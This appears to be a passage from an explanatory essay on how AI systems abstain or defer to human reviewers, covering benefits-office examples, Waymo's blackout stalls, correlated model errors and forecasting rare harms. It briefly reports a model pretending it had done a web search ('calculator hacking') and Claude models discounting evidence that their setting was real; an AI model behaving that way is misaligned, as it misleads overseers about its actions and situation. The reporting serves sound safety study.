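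They ran such a test on a second set of tasks, in which the agent handled customers' orders for a shop. The search raised the share of tasks earning full marks from 42% to 61% on the tasks it used, but on 32 new impossible tasks the share stayed at 25%. The agent also completed only 9 of 32 new possible tasks, down from 19. A search that also rewarded completing possible tasks kept that figure at 19 and scored 31% on the impossible ones, a gain of two tasks. Each agent tried each new task only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

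The agents struggled most with obstacles that appeared only after they had started work, such as an order that turned out to belong to someone else. Eleven of the new shop tasks had such an obstacle, and neither the original agent nor the improved ones stopped correctly on any of them. Asking the agent to reconsider was more promising in the shop tasks, where a single neutral challenge led it to correct 58% of its wrong judgements about whether a task was possible and to reverse only 2.5% of its right ones. The same kind of challenge brought no such gain in the computer tasks, which were scored differently.

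An agent can also misjudge its whole situation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real.

### Finding the gaps nobody expected

Systems detect familiar kinds of ignorance far better than new ones. The successful methods all start with some knowledge of what to look for, whether that is a list of groups, a minimum distance between old and new cases, or thousands of examples of broken problems. A housing office can use them to catch missing payslips, contradictory dates and types of household it has already misjudged. It should not treat a system's high confidence as evidence that a claim contains nothing new.

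To find the remaining gaps, caseworkers have to check a random sample of the claims the system was confident about. If an unsuspected fault affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected claim. At twenty minutes per claim, checking them takes 1,000 hours, which is feasible. A fault that affects one claim in 100,000 would need a sample of 300,000 for the same chance. In either case, the caseworker must be able to see from the file that something is wrong.

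## Does handing a case to a person make the decision safer?

Caseworkers have to read the random sample of confident decisions and decide every claim the system defers. Their involvement makes decisions safer if they are more accurate than the system on the claims they receive, form their own judgement instead of repeating the system's, and reach each claim before the delay does harm. The Swedish mammography trial did fairly well on all three conditions, but a benefits office could struggle with any of them.

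### Accuracy on the hard claims

Caseworkers' overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they decide deferred claims, because those claims are harder than average. Suppose caseworkers are right on 95% of all claims but on only 75% of those the system defers, and the system would have been right on 80% of the deferred claims. Deferring 100,000 claims would then cause 5,000 more errors than letting the system decide them.

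Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person sees an AI system's answer and then decides. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. It compared very different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23).

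The result depended heavily on which party was stronger. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One research team tried the same set-up on several tasks, including these two:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% | 69% |
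| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when they shouldn't. If so, caseworkers help an office most on the kinds of claim they already judge more accurately than the software, and letting them overrule it on other claims may reduce accuracy.

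These experiments are better evidence against having a person check every answer than against deferral. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22), but with so few experiments it could easily be due to chance.

The same researchers have since built a version of their analysis that updates itself, using AI agents to find papers and extract results. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, nearly all of them new to the analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Combinations did better where people and AI divided the work. This is encouraging for learning to defer,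 although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so the exact figures need some caution.

A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms at a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. For every 1,000 healthy women, that is 173 false alarms in the early morning and 283 in the late morning.

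Ordinary learning to defer uses one fixed estimate of a reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case. Mou and colleagues replace it with an estimate that depends on the reviewer's recent record. Suppose that at nine o'clock a caseworker is 90% likely to be right about the tenant with three jobs, but only 75% likely by noon, while the system is 80% likely to be right all day. The system should defer the claim at nine and decide it itself at noon. The method tracks such changes by feeding the reviewer's latest known result, right or wrong, into a neural network that keeps a running memory of earlier results. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, the method was more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The reviewers were simulated, though some copied the way real people's accuracy had changed.

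The method depends on learning quickly whether the reviewer was right. A benefits office may not learn of a mistake until an appeal succeeds months later, too late to act on the caseworker's tiredness that morning. The office could mix in old claims with settled answers, but if one file in 20 were a test, a caseworker who read 40 files a day would see only two, too few to track one person's accuracy through the day. Over a year, results from a dozen caseworkers would still show whether accuracy usually drops before lunch, and the office could plan breaks or send the hardest claims earlier.

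### Independence from the machine

Suppose caseworkers check 100,000 of the system's decisions, of which 10,000 are wrong. If they catch 90% of the errors, 1,000 remain. If equally skilled caseworkers tend to accept whatever the system recommends and so miss 70% of its errors, 7,000 remain, though the office pays the same wages.

Many governments assume that human oversight makes automated decisions safer. Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that research supports none of the three approaches.

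People with the authority to overrule a machine cannot necessarily tell when it is wrong. Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to scrutinise a decision less once a machine has made a recommendation. Police in London who used live facial recognition believed its matches were right three times as often as they were. But people also reject good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention. Some were also harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

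The evidence is mixed, since child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. Green's other objection is that a rule requiring human oversight can make officials feel safe about adopting a poor tool, and lets the tool's vendor and the officials who approved it blame whoever signed off the decision. This holds even if some reviewers do well. It is a strong argument against counting sign-off as a safeguard, but a weaker one against deferral, in which the system need not give the reviewer a recommendation.

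Five recent experiments suggest that showing the caseworker the system's best guess, as many offices would still be tempted to do, can cause a lot of damage when the guess is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Everyone could decline to answer. Some people also had access to an AI model that the researchers had chosen because it got these questions wrong almost every time.

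| Experiment (no money at stake) | Answers declined without AI | Answers declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Live AI, on request | 36% | 6% |
| Stored AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% |
| Stored answers, people also rated their confidence | 17% | 1% |
| Stored answers, no confidence ratings | 32% | 2% |
| Stored answers, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

Without money at stake, people with no AI answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI answered 9.2% correctly. The AI therefore led some people to give up right answers, or answers they could have worked out, as well as encouraging guesses from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. People with AI had an average confidence of 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for people without it.

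In three of the experiments, some people gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice less often and gave more right answers, but most still answered almost every question. When the advice appeared automatically, they declined 7% of the questions, got 14% right and got about 79% wrong, so a person would lose about 39 cents over six questions at those rates. People without AI would lose about 4 cents, and anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

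The experiments test an extreme case, because the AI was almost always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues do not know whether advice that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. Trained caseworkers may also be more careful than volunteers answering film trivia for small payments. Still, the claims a system defers are the ones where its guess is most likely to be wrong, and caseworkers often ask for another payslip because they recognise that they don't know the answer. An office should therefore be cautious about attaching the system's guess to a deferred claim.

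Abstaining on some claims may also change how caseworkers treat the system's advice on others. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 455 people each made eight personal finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group got advice every time, while the other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups then got the same kind of advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers counted how often people switched to the option the AI recommended.

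Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, 53.3% of decisions followed the AI's advice if it sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it always gave advice. Among everyone else, the figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The self-rated experts may have found an AI that did not comment on everything less tiring. But when that AI abstained, the other one recommended an alternative even to people who had already chosen well, which may have put some of them off.

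Caseworkers probably think of themselves as experts, so a system that abstains on hard claims could make them more willing to accept its advice on the rest. That helped in this experiment because all the advice was sound. In a benefits office, caseworkers would also be more willing to accept the system's confident mistakes, which a confidence threshold doesn't catch.

A simple precaution is to have caseworkers record their own answer before they see the system's, much as the Swedish radiologists read each scan before turning on the software's marks. The two judgements are still not fully independent, because both rely on the same file. If an employer has reported the wrong income, the caseworker and the system can make the same mistake without either influencing the other.

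### When the queue grows

Even an accurate and independent caseworker is little help to a family that loses its home before she opens the file. Suppose the system defers 100,000 claims a year, and a reviewer needs twelve minutes for each because she only has to settle the doubtful point. She can review 40 a day, or 8,800 over 220 working days. The office therefore needs 12 reviewers, because 11 would fall 3,200 claims behind each year.

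Then the government changes the rules on part-time earnings, and the system flags four claims in ten as uncertain instead of one. Referrals rise to 400,000 a year, which requires about 45 reviewers. (If every referral got the twenty minutes that a full reading takes, the office would need about 19 reviewers before the change and 76 after it.) Until the office can hire and train more reviewers, 1,818 claims arrive each working day and the existing twelve clear 480. After 20 working days, nearly 27,000 claims are waiting, which would take the twelve reviewers eleven weeks to clear even if no more arrived.

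The system correctly detected that the claims had changed and deferred the ones it could no longer judge. A system that missed the change would have made wrong decisions instead of creating a queue. A system that is better at recognising its limits can therefore overwhelm the people who review its deferred cases more suddenly.

Methods for learning to defer usually assign each review a fixed penalty, or none, however many cases are already waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue. Its model penalises each wrong answer the system gives, each review, and each period that a case spends waiting. If reviewers finish one case per period, a queue of b cases accumulates b(b + 1)/2 periods of waiting before it clears. Doubling the queue from ten cases to twenty almost quadruples the total, from 55 periods to 210.

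They prove that the best policy is to defer a case only when

(1 − p) × cost of an error > M,

where p is the system's probability of being right and M is the full cost of one more referral. M includes the reviewer's time and the extra waiting that the referral causes for later cases. It plays the part of d in Chow's rule, but it depends on the queue. Suppose an error costs 1. If M is 0.1 on a quiet day, the system should defer every claim on which its confidence is below 90%. If a backlog has raised M to 0.3, it should defer only those below 70%. A claim at 80% would go to a caseworker on the quiet day, while the system would decide an identical claim during the backlog. When the queue is full, the system has to decide everything.

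This may be the cheapest policy overall, but an office would find it hard to explain to a claimant who fared worse only because they applied in a busy month.

The method also has to learn how accurate the system is at each level of confidence, and it can learn this only from cases that a person has reviewed. A run of lucky results could make answers given with 80% confidence look safe when they are not. The method would then stop deferring those answers, and nobody would discover the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a cautious estimate of accuracy, which sends more cases to reviewers until the evidence is good. They tested the method on mathematics problems and medical exam questions. Allowing for the queue made no difference when reviewers could finish each medical question before the next arrived, but it was essential when they were slower.

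Two assumptions in the model limit how far this applies to the office: reviewers are always right, and the difficulty of one case is unrelated to the difficulty of the next. A change in the rules breaks the second assumption, because it makes thousands of claims hard on the same day. As the queue grew, the method would let the system decide more claims, just when the system had become less reliable. Evidence of this would arrive late, because it would come from reviewing the claims in that queue.

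### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo runs a driverless taxi service there with about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published three days later, gives the company's account. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go. Waymo introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and says they had worked well in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but many requests for confirmation arrived at once. The remote workers fell behind, and some cars waited too long for an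 answer and added to the congestion on already jammed streets. As the outage went on, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

At a hearing in March 2026, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during the blackout (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the local transportation authority, reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably a count of stops, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

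Waymo's other support lines were also backed up. City dispatchers called its hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent long periods on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. One passenger, whose car had stopped a minute from his destination, gave up on customer support after about three minutes and walked home. He told Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, that it was "better safe than sorry", which was a reasonable view for a passenger but not for people waiting for an ambulance.

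Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than faulty software in the cars. The arithmetic supports this. Suppose each of 1,000 cars needs help 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average ten cars need help at once, and the chance that more than 25 do is less than one in 50,000, so a team of 25 remote workers would seem more than enough. In a blackout, the cars all need help for the same reason. If every car sends a request, each worker has 40 to answer, and a safeguard sized for rare, separate requests can fail.

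Waymo has not published its staffing for that day. In February 2026 it had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Even if all 70 had handled only San Francisco, 1,000 simultaneous requests would have meant 14 for each worker. At 30 seconds a request, the last car would have waited about seven minutes, and might then have reached another dark signal at the next corner. Delays can also cause further delays. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith pointed out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that robotaxis were blocking one another, so workers might have needed to free particular cars first. He speculated that a poor system for sorting requests could have made the delays much worse than the staff shortage alone would have.

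Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests. It now sends its cars information about regional outages, and a company director told the hearing that during such an outage the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at a dark traffic light. The cars had been sending essentially the same request repeatedly, and one decision at headquarters could resolve it for all of them. A benefits office could do the same. If 300,000 of its extra referrals depend on how to count part-time earnings under the new rules, a single ruling would clear far more of the queue than 34 more reviewers would.

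The new arrangement also removes a human check in conditions where a car may still need one. Police officers directed traffic by hand at many intersections during the blackout, and in November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis partly because of how they handle manually controlled intersections (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

A prompt answer from a person can be wrong too. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. Waymo says its cars can reject a remote worker's suggestion, but this one did not. The senator's office asked seven companies how often their cars need help from remote workers, and all seven refused to say. At the San Francisco hearing, Waymo also declined to give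 the ratio of remote workers to cars. Without those two figures, a city cannot work out whether a company has enough staff for an ordinary day, let alone for another blackout.

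## Does caution in each case make a whole population safe?

Each Waymo car that stopped at a dark traffic signal and asked for confirmation was being cautious, but many such requests at once helped jam the streets. Most methods for limiting a system's mistakes also consider one case at a time. Chow's rule, for example, adds up the expected losses on separate claims as if the claims were unrelated. An office with a million claimants also has to ask whether its errors will occur together, which groups the system abstains on, how its decisions change the people they concern, and which harms are too rare for its tests to reveal.

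### Errors that strike together

Suppose each of the office's million decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent. The office should expect about 10,000 errors a year. The standard deviation, which measures how far the total typically differs from its average, is the square root of 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 100. The total will almost always be between 9,700 and 10,300.

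Now suppose there is a 1% chance each year that one fault gives all one million families the wrong decision, and that otherwise the system makes no errors. The average is still 10,000 wrong decisions a year, but the standard deviation is about 100,000.

Chow's rule treats the two systems as equally good because it uses only the expected loss. An office needs to distinguish between them, because an appeals team large enough for 10,300 errors would cope every year with the first system but would be overwhelmed by the second. If the errors on any two claims have a correlation of even 0.01, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 means that they always occur together, the standard deviation of the number of errors rises from 100 to about 10,000.

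One advantage of a shared fault is that the office may notice it quickly, although Robodebt showed that a visible fault can still last a long time. A daily limit on how many payments the software may stop also works best against this kind of error.

### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They show that monoculture can make decisions worse even if nothing unexpected happens and the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list.

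Suppose one applicant is outstanding. Each firm's own recruiters rank her first half the time, while a shared algorithm ranks her first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires her whenever she is in its top two, which is 72% of the time. If both rely on their recruiters, the first firm has a 50% chance of hiring her, and if it fails, the second has an independent 50% chance, for a total of 75%. This ignores the small chance that both firms prefer the same wrong applicant. Yet neither firm would gain if it alone switched back to its recruiters. Against a rival that uses the algorithm, a firm has a 36% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and 35% with its recruiters.

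This paradox doesn't apply directly to benefits offices, because they don't compete for claimants, but the reason for it does. A second opinion adds information only if it is at least partly independent of the first, so an appeal that runs the claim through the same software will repeat the original mistake.

Several systems may also make decisions about the same person. If three agencies each wrongly refuse 5% of people, and their errors are independent, all three will wrongly refuse about 125 people in a million. If they use the same software and it makes the same mistakes for each agency, all three will wrongly refuse 50,000. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure this problem by dividing the observed rate of such total failures by the rate expected from independent errors. For the agencies with the same software, the result is 400. In the researchers'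 tests on census and credit records, models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate records from the same source, although their error rates were almost identical. Building models on a shared foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. On photographs of faces, it led to fewer shared failures than training each model from scratch.

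Evidence from real decisions comes mainly from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and the vendor's models use the results to recommend them or not. On average the models recommend against 41.8% of applications, which usually means rejection. Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them, compared with about 3% if the four decisions were independent and made at the average rate. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, were not recommended for any.

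The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session can count against her many times. Some applicants may also have been poor candidates for every job they tried, and the data include no separate measure of ability. For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The rate of total rejection in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. But the researchers made their invented applicants about equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability, which weakens the comparison.

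*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the same pattern in several other settings. Improving the models mostly did not reduce it, and cases that human experts also got wrong explained only part of it.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on a single algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a different model of a hiring market and also concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave.

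The argument about fixed numbers is persuasive for jobs but not for benefits, because everyone who meets the conditions is entitled to them. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people would find work if firms used different algorithms and each hired everyone above a fixed score. Using several algorithms for one benefit would still be a poor solution, because identical claims would get different answers. An office would do better to keep one system, which it can audit, and make sure that appeals don't depend on it.

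### Do different language models make different mistakes?

An office that has another company's model check a language model's answers may still miss errors, because the two models can make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. On a set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even if different companies had made them.

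More recent results point the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models that were judging the same items. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

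9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 of them, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one.

Choosing a checker from a different family of models helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, start from a formula for how often two models both accept a false statement. If they accept false statements at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is

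p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, 1% of false statements would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36 between their errors, 4.2% get past both. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2%. These correlations come from one of the researchers' tests on 15 open models, where the average was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In that test, pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false statements, and pairs from different families 8.9%. When the researchers read the models' internal activity in a slightly different way, the shares were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. An office should therefore choose its checker mainly for accuracy.

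Gorbett and colleagues also describe how to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by asking each model about a statement and its opposite. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, each must have made a mistake. The test misses errors that are consistent, such as when both models accept only that 61 is larger.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which examined 67 leading models, reports a more hopeful finding. Choosing among models' answers, by vote or any other method, cannot succeed when every model is wrong, but this almost never happened on multiple-choice tests. It happened more often on open-ended questions, presumably in part because a lucky guess is much less likely there. Even when one model is right, there has to be a way to identify which one. On 98.4% of the questions about Colombian law, at least one of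 the 15 models was right, but the majority vote still did worse than the best model.

This also limits methods that treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, such as the ensembles and repeated answers described earlier. When the answers share an error, they agree, so the system won't abstain. By contrast, a caseworker who phones an employer gets information that another model reading the same file does not have.

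### Abstaining more often on some groups

Abstention usually makes a system more accurate on average, but can make it less accurate for one group. Suppose the office's software has learned that people with a small, regular monthly income usually qualify, which works well for employees. Some self-employed people also pay themselves a small, regular sum but leave the rest of their profits in the business, and the software is confidently wrong about many of them. It is less confident but more often right about self-employed people with irregular incomes. If it abstains on those cases, a larger share of its remaining decisions about self-employed people will be wrong.

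The software has high confidence on 8,000 claims from employees, of which 95% are right, and lower confidence on 1,000, of which half are right. Among the self-employed, it has high confidence on 600 claims, of which 60% are right, and lower confidence on 400, of which 75% are right. If it abstains whenever its confidence is low, the results are as follows:

| | Employees | Self-employed | Everyone |
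|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Right if the system decides every claim | 90% | 66% | 87.6% |
| Share on which it abstains | 11% | 40% | 14% |
| Right among the claims it decides | 95% | 60% | 92.6% |

The average has improved by five percentage points, but the gap between the groups has grown from 24 points to 35. This is Doku's inversion zone again, except that it occurs in one group and does not show in the overall figures.

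*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) demonstrated this effect and called it an "insidious failure mode" because the average looks good. According to the survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023), it occurs when models rely on misleading patterns like the one in the example, and the gap between groups before any abstention strongly indicates how bad it will be. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty is concentrated in groups with few records, so models also abstain more often on these groups.

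One remedy is to train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group it currently serves worst. Abstention can work well once a model is equally accurate for each group, but *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities* describes training such models as an open problem, especially when developers have little extra information about the groups.

Another remedy is to make the system abstain equally often on each group. A single confidence threshold rarely achieves this. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) proves that abstention rates will be equal across groups at every possible threshold only if the confidence scores have the same distribution in every group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested software that predicts whether pupils will answer questions correctly and set it to abstain on about 20% of predictions. The rate was similar for girls and boys, at 19–22%, but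 it was 15–18% for the younger year groups and 22–29% for the older ones. Equal rates would have required a separate threshold for each group.

Making abstention rates equal may not be worthwhile. If the housing office set separate thresholds so that the system abstained on 14% of each group, the accuracy gap would still be about 30 points, and caseworkers would review claims from 260 fewer self-employed people. Balanced rules can also miss small subgroups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that researchers usually check only broad categories, so a rule might treat self-employed people fairly overall but still fail those with foreign pensions.

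What happens after the system abstains matters more than how often it abstains. If caseworkers decide the referred claims and get 95% of them right, final decisions are right for 95% of employees and 74% of the self-employed. That gap of 21 points is slightly smaller than before the office used abstention, even though the system's own decisions have become more unequal. Referral does not always narrow the gap, since dividing tweets between a system and a simulated reviewer made the final errors more unequal. The gap would almost disappear if caseworkers decided all 1,000 self-employed claims. That would take only 200 extra hours, but somebody would first have to check the results for each group.

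### When decisions change the people they concern

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gave a mathematical account of predictions that influence what they predict, like the housing office's forecasts of who will lose their home. It distinguishes stable rules from optimal ones. A rule is stable if it is the best rule for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. A rule is optimal if no other rule would have a lower average loss, when each is judged after people have responded to it.

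Let D(θ) be the cases that arise when rule θ is in use. Rule θ is stable if no other rule has a lower loss on those same cases. To find the optimal rule, the office would have to compare each rule's loss on the cases that rule would produce.

Suppose the office offers debt advice to tenants and adjusts the amount each year. In suitable units, t hours of advice cost t²/2, and each hour is worth z to the tenant. If z were fixed, the best choice would be t = z, so the office measures z every year and sets t to match. But tenants trust a small service less, so z is 0.8 × t.

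1. In the first year, the office offers 10 hours. Each is worth 8, so the total value is 80, the cost is 50 and the net benefit is 30.
2. The office sees that an hour is worth 8 and offers 8 hours. Each is now worth 6.4, and the net benefit falls to 19.2.
3. It then offers 6.4 hours, and the net benefit falls to about 12.3.

The amount of advice keeps shrinking towards zero, which is the only stable point. Zero is also the worst amount the office could choose, because any advice would have a positive net benefit. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a stable rule can be the worst choice and that the loss from settling on it can be arbitrarily large.

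The office would have trouble noticing this from its own records. By the end, they would show that an hour of advice is worth almost nothing, which would be accurate only because the service had shrunk so much. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) calls a predictor stable if the data resulting from its use cannot refute it. When a rule affects the data used to check it, good calibration on recent cases is therefore weak evidence that the rule is good.

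Retraining may also never settle. Suppose the office sends support workers to an estate if it predicts that more than 15% of tenants will fall behind on the rent. Support lowers that share from 20% to 10%. After a year of support, the software predicts 10%, so the office withdraws the workers, and the share goes back up to 20%. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that threshold rules like this may have no stable point, and notes that they are common in practice.

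Stability is still useful. *Performative Prediction* proves that stable and optimal rules are close together when the loss has certain mathematical properties and people respond only weakly to the rule. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that stability is easier to reach and to certify, since the main methods require only retraining. For a rule that hardly affects what people do, such as one that checks last month's payslips, ordinary retraining is probably good enough.

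Even the optimal rule can do harm if the loss it minimises leaves out something important. If the office counts only wrong predictions, it could score well by refusing help to everyone it expects to lose their home, because the refusals would make those predictions come true. It would have to count evictions as well. To find out whether its rule causes them, the office could use a different rule in some randomly chosen districts and compare how tenants fare. It cannot learn this from records made under its usual rule, which may also lack outcomes for claims on which the system abstained.

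### Harms too rare for ordinary tests

Suppose the office tests its system on 10,000 claims and finds no serious failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of finding no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is therefore the upper limit on the failure rate with 95% confidence. For 10,000 tests, the limit is about 0.03%, so a national system that makes ten million decisions could still make about 3,000 serious failures.

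The true number of failures may be zero, but showing that it is no higher than ten would take three million tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent and resemble the real cases. If the office made its 10,000 test claims by writing ten close variants of each of 1,000 old claims, they might count for little more than 1,000 tests, and the upper limit would be closer to 30,000 failures.

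A language model that answers a question safely once may still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of answering it dangerously next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability, p, for each test question, even if the model never gives the dangerous answer in testing. They take the ten questions with the highest probabilities and plot −log(−log p) against the logarithm of each question's rank. The points should lie close to a straight line, which they extend to predict how risky the riskiest questions would be in a much larger set.

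One study used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, mainly for requests about making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of these cases. That is useful for deciding whether to investigate, but a benefits office that expected 30 harmful answers might get 300. The forecasts also depend heavily on the few riskiest questions in the test set, and they assume that users will ask the same kinds of question as the testers.

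OpenAI has tried to make the tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. They used the results to forecast how often the new model would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after its release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time.

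The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming it would misbehave as often as the previous model, although they did better where rates changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model. This is encouraging because engineers can fix such differences, whereas they can't know in advance what users will ask.

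Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than forecasting a known one. With about 700,000 conversations, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.43 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues could rule out new kinds only above 2.86 per 100,000, nearly seven times higher. Their limit was higher because they assumed that their search might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million.

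A benefits office could copy the method by running last year's claims through new software before using it. It could also test more of the claims where it expects trouble. If one claim in 1,000 involves a foreign pension, a random sample of 10,000 claims will include only about ten of them. If the office instead tested 3,000 foreign-pension claims and found no failures, it could put an upper bound of 0.1% on their failure rate. Ten million claims would include about 10,000 with foreign pensions, so at that rate at most about ten of them would fail.

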